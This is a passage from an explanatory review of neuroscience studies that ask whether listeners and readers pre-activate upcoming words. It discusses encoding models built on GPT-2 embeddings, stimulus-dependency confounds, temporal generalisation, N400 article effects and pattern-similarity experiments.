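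The same reviewer suggested fitting the regression to every second word, to break the link between neighbouring words. Schönmann and colleagues answered that this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Words two places apart are also related, as the calculation above illustrates.

### Whether any pre-activation remains

Stimulus dependencies can produce pre-onset encoding, but two reviewers pointed out that the paper leaves open whether they produce all of it in the brain or whether some pre-activation remains once they are accounted for.

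One of them proposed testing this by predicting each word's embedding from the word before it, then using the predicted embedding in the encoding model instead of the real one. If the predicted embedding did about as well before word onset, dependencies would explain most of the effect. Schönmann and colleagues found the idea interesting but warned that if the real embedding did better, the difference would not necessarily be due to prediction. The part of an embedding that the previous word can't predict is what residualisation leaves behind, and that part also predicts the sound.

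Another reviewer suggested removing the acoustic features from the analysis, as speech researchers often do. Schönmann and colleagues replied that this would not address their argument, because they use sound only as an example of something that carries information about the stimulus but cannot predict. They do not claim that sound in particular contaminates the brain recordings. In the one-number case, controlling for loudness would remove *z*ₜ but leave any unmeasured property of the current word that the brain also carries.

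Removing all traces of earlier words from the brain activity itself does not help either. Schönmann and colleagues noted in their first reply that this would also remove the effect of interest. A listener can only predict the next word from what came before, so any real prediction would be related to the earlier words and would be removed with them.

They therefore say that this kind of analysis cannot separate pre-activation from stimulus dependencies, and that they did not set out to decide whether pre-activation happens. They accept that language processing may well be predictive, and cite many studies in which reading times and brain responses vary with how predictable a word is. But the brain responses in those studies mostly come after the word begins, so they are less direct evidence of prediction than pre-onset encoding had seemed to be.

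The paper sometimes makes a stronger claim, that stimulus dependencies can fully explain the supposed signs of prediction. The controls show that both signs can appear without any prediction, so neither is evidence of prediction on its own. But the controls don't measure how much of the brain's score comes from dependencies, so they can't rule out that prediction also contributes.

The argument also applies to comparisons between people or brain regions. A reviewer asked whether dependencies could explain why some regions show more pre-onset encoding than others. Schönmann and colleagues did not try to explain the differences, but they mentioned that one of the Holmes listeners had higher scores before word onset than after it. Differences in noise, or in how long the activity at each site lasts, seem a more likely explanation than that this person predicted words without processing them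 when they arrived.

### Requiring the brain to beat the passive baseline

Schönmann and colleagues propose that future studies count pre-onset encoding as evidence for prediction only if the brain scores higher than a passive control system, such as the sound. A higher score would mean that the brain activity contains more information about the coming word than the stimulus already supplies. None of their MEG recordings met this standard. The brain recordings from the podcast study do not seem to meet it either, since Schönmann and colleagues report that the podcast's sound gave higher scores before word onset than Goldstein and colleagues had reported for the patients' brains.

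This check is useful, and it is easy to run because every study of listening has a recording of what people heard. But a direct comparison of the two scores is biased against the brain. Brain recordings contain a lot of measurement noise, which lowers the correlation, while the nine numbers that describe the sound contain almost none.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sound correlates at 0.5 with the current word and that neighbouring words again correlate at 0.3. The sound then scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 before word onset. A brain that correlates at 0.15 with the current word scores 0.045 from dependencies alone. If real prediction added another 0.05, the brain would score 0.095. That is below the sound's 0.15, so the brain would fail the proposed standard even though more than half of its score came from prediction.

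Schönmann and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that MEG is noisy and that cleaner recordings, such as ECoG, might meet the standard. Another option would be to divide each score by the same system's score for the current word, since noise lowers both. In the example, the ratio would be 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3 for the sound and 0.095 / 0.15 = 0.63 for the brain. However, brain responses to a word continue after it ends, which could raise the brain's ratio even without prediction.

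For a similar reason, a brain score above the baseline would not be conclusive evidence of prediction. Listeners remember what recent words meant, and nine numbers about the sound contain very little of that meaning. A brain that remembered "cookies" and "entice" but predicted nothing could carry more information about "monkeys" than the sound does. Schönmann and colleagues called their standard a necessary criterion in their first reply to the reviewers, and in the published paper they wrote only that exceeding the baseline "might indicate" a predictive representation. A fairer baseline would combine the sound with the meanings of the earlier words and let both fade gradually, as they presumably do in the brain.

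## Checking when the signal appears and whether it matches the word's own code

Even a brain score above the passive baseline would not be conclusive evidence of pre-activation, so researchers need other tests. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues used two. They first checked when information about the next word appears in brain activity, since pre-activation would put it there before the word begins. They then checked whether the activity before a word resembles the activity the word itself evokes.

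They ran both tests on the Holmes MEG recordings and on the podcast's electrode recordings, using embeddings from the eighth of GPT-2's 12 layers, each compressed to 50 numbers. For each Holmes listener, they analysed the 30 brain regions that scored highest in the other two listeners, so they did not choose and test regions on the same person's data. They circulated a first draft in 2024, and eLife published the paper with its peer reviews in April 2026, before any revision. The work is not fully independent of the passive-control study by Schönmann and colleagues, because Jakub Szewczyk is an author of both papers and both use the Holmes recordings.

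### Adding the next word to the model

At 151 moments around the onset of each word, the researchers compared an encoding model that received only the current word with one that also received the next *d* words. The gain at lag *τ* is:

Δ*R*(*d*, *τ*) = *R*(*X* ⊕ *Z*(*d*), *τ*) − *R*(*X*, *τ*)

*X* is the embedding of the current word, and *Z*(*d*) is a compressed description that includes the added words. This method adapts the forecast score of Caucheteux and colleagues to recordings with enough time resolution to show when each gain begins.

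The median time from one word's onset to the next was about 230 ms. Suppose the current word is "the" in "entice the monkeys". For roughly the first 230 ms after "the" begins, the listener has heard none of "monkeys", so a gain in that period from adding "monkeys" would suggest that the activity already carries information about that word.

Azizpour and colleagues found no such gain. Adding the next word improved the score only once the listener had begun to hear it, and the same was true of each later word. To favour an effect, they then kept only the MEG regions that showed some average gain in the first 230 ms, but they still saw no noticeable improvement. Electrodes over the inferior frontal gyrus gave the same result. Previous words did improve the score, even after the current word had begun.

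### What the future-word test could miss

Brain scores are correlations, so they do not simply add up when predictors are combined. If two predictors are uncorrelated with each other and correlate with the activity at *a* and *b*, their best combination correlates with it at √(*a*² + *b*²). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activity correlates at 0.1 with the embedding of the word a listener expects. People often expect the wrong word, so suppose also that expected and actual words correlate at 0.3. The actual next word then correlates with the activity at 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If the current word alone scores 0.15, adding the next word raises the score to √(0.15² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.153.

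A listener could therefore be predicting throughout the story and still produce a gain of only 0.003. Fitting the extra predictors might cancel even that gain. A reviewer complained that the paper largely lacks significance tests and measures of variability, so it is hard to say how small a gain the researchers could have detected.

Another of their results suggests that they did miss something. The next word's embedding predicted the activity before that word's onset even after they had removed from the embedding whatever the eight preceding words could linearly predict. The remainder should have been nearly unrelated to the current word's embedding, so adding the next word's embedding to the model should have produced some gain, whether the cause was prediction or stimulus dependencies, but the gain was probably too small to see.

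The choice of embeddings also affects how informative the test is. The main analysis used these decorrelated embeddings, which leave out the part of "monkeys" that "cookies" and "entice" can predict. A listener could most easily predict that same part, so removing it makes the test less sensitive to prediction. The researchers also tried the original GPT-2 embeddings, but GPT-2's activations at "the" already contain much of what it uses to predict "monkeys". If a listener makes the same prediction, adding "monkeys" provides little new information. GloVe embeddings give the most informative version of the test because they avoid both problems, and they produced the same result on the MEG recordings.

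The evidence from the podcast recordings is less clear. Goldstein and colleagues had made a similar comparison on them with arbitrary embeddings, and found that adding the upcoming word to the previous one did improve the score before onset. One possible reason for the difference is that an arbitrary embedding identifies only one word, while GPT-2's activations at that word also summarise the earlier ones. If the gain came from information that "monkeys" carries about "entice", most of it should disappear when the activations already supply that information. That would fit the stimulus-dependency account, but the gain would also disappear if it came from a prediction that listeners share with GPT-2.

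### Reading a temporal generalisation matrix

The future-word test fits new weights at every lag, so it can't show whether the code before a word's onset matches the code after it. Temporal generalisation checks this by fitting a model at one moment and testing it at another. King and Dehaene (2014) set out the method for decoders in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, and it also works for encoding models.

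The researcher fits weights *w*(*t*) at lag *t*, uses them to predict activity for held-out words, and correlates the predictions with the recorded activity at every other lag *t*′:

*R*(*t*, *t*′) = corr(*w*(*t*) · *x*, *y*(*t*′))

Doing this for all 151 lags gives a square matrix. Each row belongs to the lag at which the researcher fitted the model, and each column to the lag at which they tested it. The diagonal, where the two lags are the same, contains the ordinary brain scores. The rest of the matrix distinguishes processes that can look identical on the diagonal:

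| Pattern in the matrix | Activity that could produce it |
|---|---|
| A narrow band along the diagonal | The information passes through a series of different patterns |
| A filled square | One pattern persists |
| A separate patch away from the diagonal | A pattern fades and later returns |
| A patch of scores below chance | A pattern returns with its sign reversed |

*Neural representation of words within phrases* used such matrices to study adjectives and nouns. A patch away from the diagonal would mean that a word's representation re-emerges later in the phrase. To look for pre-activation, a researcher can take the row for a model fitted about 300 ms after word onset, when the response to the word is strongest, and check its scores in the columns before onset. If listeners pre-activate "monkeys" in the same form that hearing the word evokes, those scores should be positive.

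How positive they should be depends on the strength of the signal. If the numbers in the embedding are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the weights contain no estimation error, then:

*R*(*t*, *t*′) = *R*(*t*′, *t*′) × cos *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between the two sets of weights. Its cosine is 1 if they are proportional to each other and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the ordinary brain score 200 ms before onset is 0.04. A model fitted after onset can then score at most 0.04, and it scores 0.02 if the codes are only partly similar, with a cosine of 0.5. A low score in this part of the matrix may therefore reflect a weak signal rather than a different code, so the right comparison is with the diagonal score at the same test lag.

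Estimation error also makes the matrix asymmetric. King and Dehaene note that a model fitted on a strong signal transfers better to a weak one than a model fitted on a weak signal does to a strong one, so fitting after onset and testing before it is more sensitive than the reverse. Variation in timing between occurrences blurs the matrix in both directions.

When decoders fail to generalise, researchers usually infer that different neurons were active. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* makes this inference about linear decoders that each work at their own moment but not at the other's. Azizpour and colleagues fitted their models separately at each region or electrode, so they tested whether the same place responds to the same features of a word in the same way. Their models would not generalise between a prediction held in frontal cortex and a heard word processed in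 temporal cortex, even if the two regions used the same features.

### The overlap in the last 400 ms

The model fitted at 300 ms predicted activity no earlier than about 400 ms before word onset, while ordinary encoding predicted it up to a second before. Most of the early signal therefore has a different code from the response to the heard word.

The researchers next took the activity at each moment before onset and removed whatever a regression could predict from the activity after onset. The overlap disappeared, but ordinary encoding before onset remained largely intact. If that encoding had consisted entirely of pre-activation in the word's own code, removing the shared activity should have eliminated it.

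These results are good evidence that the full second of pre-onset encoding is not an early copy of the response to the word. They are weaker evidence about the last 400 ms before onset, which is longer than the typical gap between words and is when a listener would be most expected to pre-activate the next one. The overlap there may only reflect gradual change in brain signals. MEG activity in these recordings stays correlated with itself for up to about a second, and the researchers also smoothed it over 100 ms. Removing the shared activity can't distinguish this explanation from real pre-activation, because it would remove both.

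Comparing predictable with unpredictable words might help distinguish gradual signals from pre-activation. Gradual signals should produce about the same overlap for both kinds of word, while pre-activation should produce more for predictable words. The paper's title says that pre-onset encoding "does not reflect pre-activation", which is a somewhat stronger claim than the current evidence supports.

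A reviewer suggested that some encoding survived decorrelation because the regression could relearn dependencies that remain in the language, and Azizpour and colleagues agreed that this might be the explanation. Results in their first draft also supported it. Most of the pre-onset encoding in the MEG recordings disappeared when they used arbitrary embeddings, and the rest disappeared when they also removed repeated word pairs. But removing the pairs cut the MEG data from ten hours to about two and a half, which may have been too little to detect a weak effect.

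### Predictions in a different format

One reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that a prediction need not resemble the response to the heard word. The brain might hold it in a compressed form, or as probabilities spread over several words, and convert it when the word arrives. A listener could then predict every word without the temporal generalisation test detecting it. The eLife editors called the evidence for the paper's conclusion incomplete, partly because the paper had not dealt with this possibility.

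Azizpour and colleagues accepted that temporal generalisation rules out only early use of the same code. They replied that the future-word test does not have this limitation, because the regression can learn a new code at every lag. They argued that if the brain represented upcoming words in "any linearizable format", adding those words should have improved the score.

They are right that the future-word test does not require a shared format, but it does require a linear relation between the next word's embedding and the activity. If a listener's activity reflects an average of the possible next words' embeddings, weighted by probability, the actual word's embedding will usually correlate with that average. The test could then detect the prediction, though the signal would be faint when the listener is unsure. But if the pattern for "monkeys" after "entice" has nothing in common with the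 pattern for "monkeys" after "photograph", no single set of linear weights would fit both, and neither test would detect the prediction. The reply therefore answers part of the objection, though the doubts about how small a gain the test can detect still apply.

The objection also makes prediction harder to test. A memory of the preceding words would also produce activity that is related to the next word but looks nothing like the brain's response to that word. Someone who proposes a separate format for predictions has to describe that format, or at least say how its effects would differ from those of memory.

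Experiments outside language show that temporal generalisation can find pre-activation. *Neural Evidence for Action-Related Somatosensory Predictions* used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, to study touches to the fingers. Decoders trained on activity from 300 to 800 ms after an expected touch could identify the finger from activity about 150 to 130 ms before the touch. Here, the prediction resembled a late stage of the response.

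A visual experiment gives some support to the format objection. In *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, participants compared what they saw with an orientation they held in mind. Patterns for the remembered orientation, taken from just before the stimulus, matched patterns for the seen orientation only between about 50 and 150 ms after the stimulus appeared, although the seen orientation could be decoded for up to 500 ms. The statistical evidence for the match was modest, but an expectation and a perception may share a code only briefly, and a researcher who tests just one row of the matrix could miss the match.

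### A code that moves while people listen

The code for a heard word also changes quickly. In *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025) recorded MEG from 21 people listening to two hours of stories. They decoded 54 language features, from speech sounds to meaning, and used temporal generalisation to measure how long each code lasted.

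At every level of language examined, the brain kept the information while changing the pattern that carried it. Information about speech sounds was decodable for 184 ms, but a decoder fitted at one moment worked for only 64 ms. The corresponding durations were 536 and 224 ms for lexical–syntactic features, and 1,392 and 720 ms for features of how words combine into phrases.

Gwilliams and colleagues propose that moving the response to each word through a sequence of patterns keeps neighbouring words from interfering with each other. They simulated a feature that switched between +1 and −1 from word to word, with each response lasting as long as an average word. When every word used the same pattern, they could recover the feature if two seconds of silence separated the words, but not at the natural pace of speech. They could recover it at the natural pace too when the response moved through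 a sequence of patterns.

This means that a test of pre-activation has no single response to "monkeys" to compare with the earlier activity. Azizpour and colleagues make this point, and it makes a model's failure to generalise weaker evidence against prediction. A model fitted at 300 ms might fail 300 ms before onset because the listener predicted nothing, or because the code changes too much over 600 ms for the model to work. Testing the same model at 900 ms, which is equally far in the other direction, could help separate these explanations. If it fails there too, while a model fitted at 900 ms succeeds, the failure before onset is little evidence against prediction. The full matrix partly addresses this problem, because a prediction that matched any stage of the later response should produce a patch of successful decoding somewhere before onset.

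A moving code might also explain why the matrix that Azizpour and colleagues obtained has patches of negative scores about a second from the diagonal. They cite a simulation by Gwilliams and colleagues in which a moving code produces similar patches. Azizpour and colleagues also tested the more obvious explanation, that the brain signal reverses its sign, and found no reversal in the recorded activity for the words where the model predicted one most clearly.

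Gwilliams and colleagues report encoding before a word is available and suggest that it could reflect prediction. But they measured timing from the end of each word, and the average word lasted 293 ms. Lexical–syntactic features became decodable 170 ms before the end and phrase-building features 190 ms before it, so on average the word had already begun.

Gwilliams and colleagues could decode only two levels throughout the period they examined, the state of the sentence's structure and word embeddings. Dependencies within the stimulus could have affected both results. The structural state changes so slowly that even a brief simulated response to it looked long-lasting, so the researchers advise caution about that result. The word embeddings came from GloVe, and they carry information about neighbouring words. The researchers could not decode them from the sound of the stories at any lag,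 so the brain activity contained information that the sound did not, at least in linear form. That information could be a prediction or a memory of what the earlier words meant.

### Whether lingering words are evidence of postdiction

Azizpour and colleagues interpret the gain from previous words as a sign of postdiction, the idea that the brain keeps recent input available and revises its interpretation as more arrives. A reviewer doubted this because people often recognise a word only around its end, when the next word begins, so the brain would naturally still be processing "the" during the first part of "monkeys". The reviewer also noted that the benefit of the previous word seemed to stop around the end of the current one, whereas persistent encoding should last for several words.

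The researchers replied that the word two places back also improves the score after the current word's onset, beyond what the previous word explains. They promised to show this more clearly and to discuss slow processing as an alternative. If the result holds, it will be better evidence that traces of earlier words persist in brain activity. The stimulus-dependency account also requires this, because activity before "monkeys" can reflect "entice" only if some trace of "entice" remains.

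To show postdiction, a researcher would need to find that a later word changes how the brain represents an earlier one, not just that the earlier word's representation lingers. In "he took a shot of the monkeys", for example, the last word makit clear that "shot" means a photograph. If the brain revises its representation of "shot", its activity after "monkeys" should carry more information about photography than it would if the sentence had ended in "whisky", even after accounting for the response to the last word itself.

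### Why fMRI and faster recordings might disagree

Future words improved the fit to fMRI recordings but not to MEG or electrode recordings. The simplest explanation is that the blood response is slow, so the listener has already heard the "future" words by the time the scanner records the signal.

Azizpour and colleagues prefer another explanation, that fMRI mainly reflects meaning built up over longer stretches of language, while faster methods such as MEG mainly capture individual words. They cite earlier work that found meaning beyond the single word in fMRI signals but mostly single-word information in MEG. If this explanation is right, the fMRI gain could still reflect a kind of prediction, but of the general meaning of what follows rather than of particular words.

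They support this by saying that each 1.5-second scan covers about eight words, so averaging the embeddings within it gives something like the meaning of a sentence. But at 2.54 words per second, a scan covers only about four words, which make a phrase more often than a sentence. The forecast score peaked at a distance of eight words, which may explain the error. Caucheteux and colleagues also summed the embeddings rather than averaging them, so the totals depend on how fast the speaker spoke. The argument still has some force because the regression combined scans over nine seconds, but it then depends more on the slow response than on what happens within one scan.

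The studies also differ in the text they gave GPT-2 and in sample size, which could affect the results. Caucheteux and colleagues gave GPT-2 up to 1,024 preceding tokens, whereas Azizpour and colleagues gave it at most 50 and removed punctuation and capitalization. A reviewer thought the short context might hide longer-range predictions. It probably matters less for next-word predictions, since GPT-2's agreement with human guesses in the podcast study levelled off at about a hundred words of context. The MEG and electrode recordings came from 12 people in total, compared with 304 for fMRI, although each Holmes listener supplied far more data.

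Another reviewer concern was that the analysis left out words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, which tend to be longer and richer in meaning. Azizpour and colleagues expect their main findings to hold when they include these words. They have also promised to use a longer context and to add more significance tests and error bars, which the April 2026 version gives for only some results.

Researchers could investigate the disagreement more directly by blurring the electrode signals from the podcast recordings to imitate the blood response, sampling them every 1.5 seconds, and repeating the fMRI analysis. If future words then improved the fit, which they did not do at full speed, the slow measurement would be enough to explain the gain. If they still did not help, the difference would more likely come from the kind of brain activity fMRI measures, the regions it covers, or the amount of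 data.

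## Designing an experiment in which the stimulus cannot supply the answer

In a recorded story, a listener's predictions and memories both come from the words already spoken, so the recording alone can't fully separate them. Researchers who write their own sentences can put the same word after different contexts, or choose contexts that have little in common except the word they lead to. They can also keep the stimulus the same and change what people know about it.

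In their review of research on reading, *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, Copeland and Payne (2026) distinguish predictability, which is a property of the text, from prediction, which is something the reader does. Many brain responses vary with predictability, but it is hard to show that the reader predicted a word before it appeared.

### Responses to unexpected words

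The best-known evidence comes from EEG. About 400 ms after a word appears, the voltage over the top and back of the head becomes more negative, a response called the N400. Every word produces one, but it is smaller for words that are easy to process in their context. For example, "baby" produces a smaller N400 after "In the crib, there is a sleeping" than after "Under the tree, there is a sleeping". The word is the same in both sentences, so its length or frequency can't explain the difference. Researchers usually measure a word's predictability as its cloze probability, the share of people who continue the sentence fragment with that word.

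The difference could still arise without prediction. Once a word appears, the reader has to integrate it, which means fitting its meaning into the sentence so far. A baby is more plausible in a crib than under a tree, so integration should take less effort with the crib, even for a reader who expected nothing.

Copeland and Payne describe an experiment that makes this explanation harder to defend. Participants read that Justin put a second house on Park Place and that he and his sister often spent hours playing a game. The expected word is "monopoly". "Chess" and "baseball" are equally implausible, but "chess" produces the smaller N400. If participants had pre-activated features of "monopoly", such as being a board game, "chess" would be easier to process because it shares them. However, "chess" is also closer in meaning than "baseball" to the scene already described, and that alone may make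 it easier to process.

*Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) compared these explanations using surprisal from GPT-3 and a measure of each word's similarity to its context. Surprisal could account for several N400 effects. This helps establish what the N400 tracks, but a word's surprisal is the same whether the brain worked out the probabilities before the word appeared or reacted to an awkward word afterwards.

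### Surprisal at several levels of language

*A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension* (Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues, 2022) looked for such effects in ordinary listening. The study used EEG from 19 people who heard an hour of *The Old Man and the Sea*, and MEG from the three Holmes listeners. It compared three regressions. The first contained only influences other than predictability, such as the sound, word frequency and an estimate of how hard each word is to integrate. The second added unexpectedness for words in the most constraining contexts, as if listeners guessed only occasionally. The third instead added GPT-2's surprisal for every word, and it predicted brain activity best in both datasets.

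The researchers then divided GPT-2's predictions into predictions about grammar, meaning and speech sounds. For meaning, they averaged the GloVe embeddings of all possible next words, weighted by probability, and measured how far the actual word was from this average. Each kind of unexpectedness had its own effect on the EEG:

| What was unexpected | Direction of the effect | Time after the word or sound began |
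|---|---|---|
| The word as a whole | Negative | Peak at about 400 ms |
| A speech sound | Negative | 100–500 ms |
| The part of speech | Positive | 200–500 ms |
| The meaning | Positive | 600–1,100 ms |

Heilbron and colleagues also tested whether expectations about words affect expectations about sounds. After the first sounds of "monkeys", a listener might still be considering "money" and "monk". The researchers weighted such candidates either by their general frequency or by the probability GPT-2 gave them in that context. The second method predicted brain activity better, so listeners seem to use the preceding context very early in recognising a word. But the word has already begun by then, so this is not evidence that listeners activated its sounds before hearing it.

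Heilbron and colleagues argue that difficulty of integration can't explain the effects, because surprisal improved the fit even when the regression included their estimate of that difficulty. But if the estimate is imperfect, controlling for it can leave a surprisal effect that has nothing to do with prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brain activity correlates at 0.1 with the true difficulty of integrating each word and has no other relation to predictability, and that the estimate and surprisal each correlate at 0.7 with the true difficulty and at 0.5 with each other. After controlling for the estimate, surprisal would still correlate with brain activity at about 0.04.

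In *Dynamic modeling of EEG responses to natural speech reveals earlier processing*, Dou, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same EEG recordings with a model that lets each word's response vary in timing as well as size. Predictable words produced smaller and earlier responses, and the predictability of the previous word also affected the response. Either a head start from prediction or easier integration would explain the earlier responses.

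### Testing for the noun at the article

A researcher can avoid the problem of integration by measuring the response to something that appears before the predicted word. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005) did this in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, using the English rule that "a" comes before consonant sounds and "an" before vowel sounds. One of their sentences begins "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", and most people expect "a kite" to follow. If the next word is "an", as in "an airplane", a reader who has already activated the sound of "kite" should notice the mismatch before seeing the noun. "A" and "an" mean the same thing, so neither should be harder to integrate.

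Thirty-two people read 80 such sentences, and the N400 to the article was smaller when the article was more expected. The result became one of the most cited pieces of evidence that people predict the form of words as well as their meaning.

A weakness of the original analysis was that it reduced about 2,560 responses to ten averages, one for each tenth of the cloze scale, and correlated these with cloze probability. All ten averages counted equally, although the lowest group contained 37.5% of the data and the highest only about 4%. At one central electrode the correlation was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.92.

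In *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people. They registered their main analyses in advance, including one that used every response separately. Raising cloze probability from 0 to 100% changed the N400 by 2.22 microvolts for nouns and 0.29 microvolts for articles. The confidence interval for articles ran from −0.08 to 0.67, well below the original article effect, which the researchers estimated from the published graph at about 1.25 microvolts.

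The article effect may still be above zero. In a further analysis, its most likely value was small and positive. But a similar pattern of 0.16 microvolts appeared before the article, when the text was identical in both conditions, so some of the small effect may be noise. In a separate test, the same readers responded clearly to errors such as "an kite", so they had not overlooked the articles.

The dispute continues. Copeland and Payne point to differences in method between the original and the replication, and call for more evidence because the effect is clearly small. One reanalysis found a significant article effect (p = 0.015) after taking the logarithm of cloze probability. Nieuwland and colleagues reply that taking the logarithm also strengthens an effect measured before the article appears, which the article cannot have caused. I think the replication is good evidence against an effect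 of the original size, but a much smaller one remains possible.

Even a true null result would be weak evidence about whether readers predict meaning. "An" doesn't rule out a kite, since the sentence could continue with "an old kite". In large collections of English text, a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only about 33% of the time. A reader who sees "an" could still expect a kite, just slightly later.

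Languages with grammatical gender avoid this problem. The Spanish article "el" signals a masculine noun whatever adjectives come in between, so it can contradict a feminine noun the reader expects. Nieuwland and colleagues report that studies using such articles have found effects, though not always of the same type and only for very predictable nouns. Evidence for predicting sounds is weaker. *Can You Hear What's Coming?* (Poulton and Nieuwland, 2022) tested 48 listeners, more than twice as many as earlier studies, and failed to replicate an early brain response that researchers had attributed to mismatches between expected and heard sounds.

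### Different contexts that lead to the same word

Unlike the article test, which checks for signs of a failed prediction, pattern-similarity studies test for the prediction itself. If two different contexts both make people expect "baby", brain activity just before the last word should be more similar than when the contexts make them expect different words.

Wang, Kuperberg and Jensen (2018), in *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns*, wrote 120 pairs of Mandarin sentences in which both sentences lead readers to expect the same word. In one pair, translated here, a sentence about a crib leads readers to expect "a sleeping baby", and a sentence about a hospital leads them to expect "a newborn baby". Only five pairs shared any content words. On average, 88% of people completed a sentence with the expected word. Twenty-six people read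 the sentences in an MEG scanner at one word per second, with at least 30 other sentences between the two members of a pair. Only one member of each pair ended with the expected word, so nobody saw that word at the end of both.

At each moment *t*, the readings from 269 sensors form a list of numbers. The researchers correlated the lists for two sentences, and compared pairs that led to the same word with pairs that led to different words:

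*D*(*t*) = mean *r*(same expected word) − mean *r*(different expected words)

Between 880 and 485 ms before the last word, the average correlation was 0.074 when the expected word was the same and 0.067 when it differed. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and 18 of the 26 readers showed it. During the previous word, the correlations were 0.066 and 0.068, which did not differ significantly.

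The researchers directly compare two stretches of brain activity that follow different words. This design avoids much of the stimulus-dependency problem because it uses no embedding of the expected word and no fitted weights, so it cannot learn to infer "Sherlock" from "Holmes".

The comparison also avoids the objection that predictions may have a different format from the response to the word itself, because it never uses the response to "baby". It only requires that expecting the word "baby" produ ​ces similar activity each time.

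The stimulus could still supply the answer through the word just before the target. To check this, the researchers selected 31 sentence pairs that had the same second-to-last word but led to different final words. If that word caused the similarity, these pairs should have been the most alike. Instead, their correlation was 0.063, compared with 0.072 for pairs that differed in that word but led to the same ending. The difference was not significant (p = 0.08), probably because so few sentences remained.

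A more serious concern is that contexts leading to the same word tend to share a topic. "Crib" and "newborn" both suggest babies before anyone predicts the word "baby", so a brain that tracked only the topic could show the same difference. The lack of a difference at the previous word is some evidence against this explanation, but it is not decisive, because an important clue such as "newborn" may arrive only with the second-to-last word. The researchers matched these words for visual complexity, frequency and grammatical class, but they do not report matching them for meaning.

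A passive control would help here too. A researcher could replace the brain activity with an average of the static embeddings of the words read so far, weighted toward recent words, and recompute *D*. If these averages were also more alike for sentences that led to the same word, as seems likely, the brain result would be weaker evidence for prediction.

Related studies look for broader expectations that don't depend on guessing a particular word. A 2020 study by Wang and colleagues used verbs such as "cautioned", which usually take a living thing as their object. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* explains that living things share more features with each other than nonliving things do, so expecting one should produce more uniform brain activity. The study found this pattern before the noun appeared. *Predicting coarse-grained semantic features in language comprehension*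 reports the same pattern after Chinese classifiers, short words between a number and a noun that can indicate whether the noun is a living thing. These contexts are less artificial because they don't force one answer. But the verbs or classifiers that come before one kind of noun may be more alike than those that come before the other.

### Separating a word's form from its meaning

Words with two unrelated meanings can help avoid the problem of similar topics. Wang, Brothers and colleagues (2023) wrote 84 sets of three English contexts for *Dissociating the pre-activation of word meaning and form during sentence comprehension*. In one set, "I went to deposit the check at the" leads to "bank", a sentence about expensive college fees leads to "loan", and "The muddy sides of the river are called the river" leads to "bank" again. The first two expected words look different but are related in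 meaning, while the first and third look the same but have unrelated meanings.

Thirty-three people read the sentences at 700 ms per word while the researchers recorded EEG. Between 391 and 309 ms before the final word, activity was more similar for pairs related in meaning than for unrelated pairs. For pairs with the same form, the extra similarity came later, between 53 and 8 ms before that word.

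The effect of meaning has the same weakness as in the Mandarin study, because words with related meanings, such as "bank" and "loan", come up in similar situations. The researchers partly addressed this by choosing unrelated pairs whose second-to-last words were as similar in meaning as those of the related pairs, and the effect remained. But they did not match the meanings of the whole contexts.

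The effect of form is more persuasive. A sentence about depositing a check and one about the muddy side of a river have little in common except the word they lead to, "bank", so a memory of the topic shouldn't make the two patterns alike. Leakage from the final word probably didn't cause the similarity either, because the researchers arranged the endings so that nobody saw the same two-meaning word twice. But this is a single effect lasting 45 ms, with p = 0.025, so it needs replication.

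Angulo-Chavira, Castellón-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions*, tested the same question without using words with two meanings, because such words can take longer to process and might have exaggerated the delay between meaning and form. They recorded EEG from 31 people reading 94 Spanish sentences. Each of 47 final words was the likely ending of two sentences, and an unexpected but plausible word always came just before it. The last three words appeared at 800 ms intervals.

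The researchers compared all 4,371 possible pairs of sentences. At each moment, they used a regression to relate the similarity in brain activity to whether the expected words were identical, how related their meanings were and how similar their spellings were. Effects of meaning, spelling and word identity appeared in that order, peaking 662, 642 and 632 ms before the final word. Effects of spelling and word identity appeared again about 110 and 38 ms before the final word.

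The late effect of spelling broadly agrees with the "bank" study, but the order of the early effects is less certain. The early spelling effect lasted about 6 ms and only just crossed the threshold for inclusion. The researchers had filtered out frequencies above 30 cycles per second, so even random fluctuations in the signal would often last that long. A p-value below 0.001 is therefore surprising for such a brief, weak effect, and I would want the order replicated before using it to choose between theories.

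### What the pause makes possible, and what it costs

All three studies showed words slowly, which gave the researchers a clear period to look for predictions. The slow pace also gave readers time to make predictions they might not make in a conversation. Wang, Kuperberg and Jensen chose the pace and the highly constraining sentences to encourage predictions. They say their study does not address whether people predict specific words when the conditions don't encourage it.

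Predictions that form in time during slow experiments may form too late in natural speech. In the "bank" study, the effect of form began 647 ms after the second-to-last word appeared, and the effect of meaning began after 309 ms. The podcast speaker said about 2.8 words per second, or one every 360 ms. If a listener needed as long as these readers did, the next word's meaning would become active only about 50 ms before the word began, and its form almost 300 ms after. Listeners may predict words faster than these readers did, or start several words earlier, but the slow experiments can't establish that they do.

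The sentences are also unusually predictable. People gave the expected ending 88% of the time in the Mandarin and "bank" studies and 93% of the time in the Spanish one, whereas guesses in the podcast study were right 28% of the time on average. These experiments are evidence that people can pre-activate a word when they have a strong expectation and enough time, but they provide much less evidence about how often people do so in ordinary listening.

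### Showing the same film again

Another way to stop the stimulus from supplying the answer is to hold it constant. When someone watches a film for the second time, the images, the sounds and the statistical relations between them are the same as before, but the viewer now knows what comes next.

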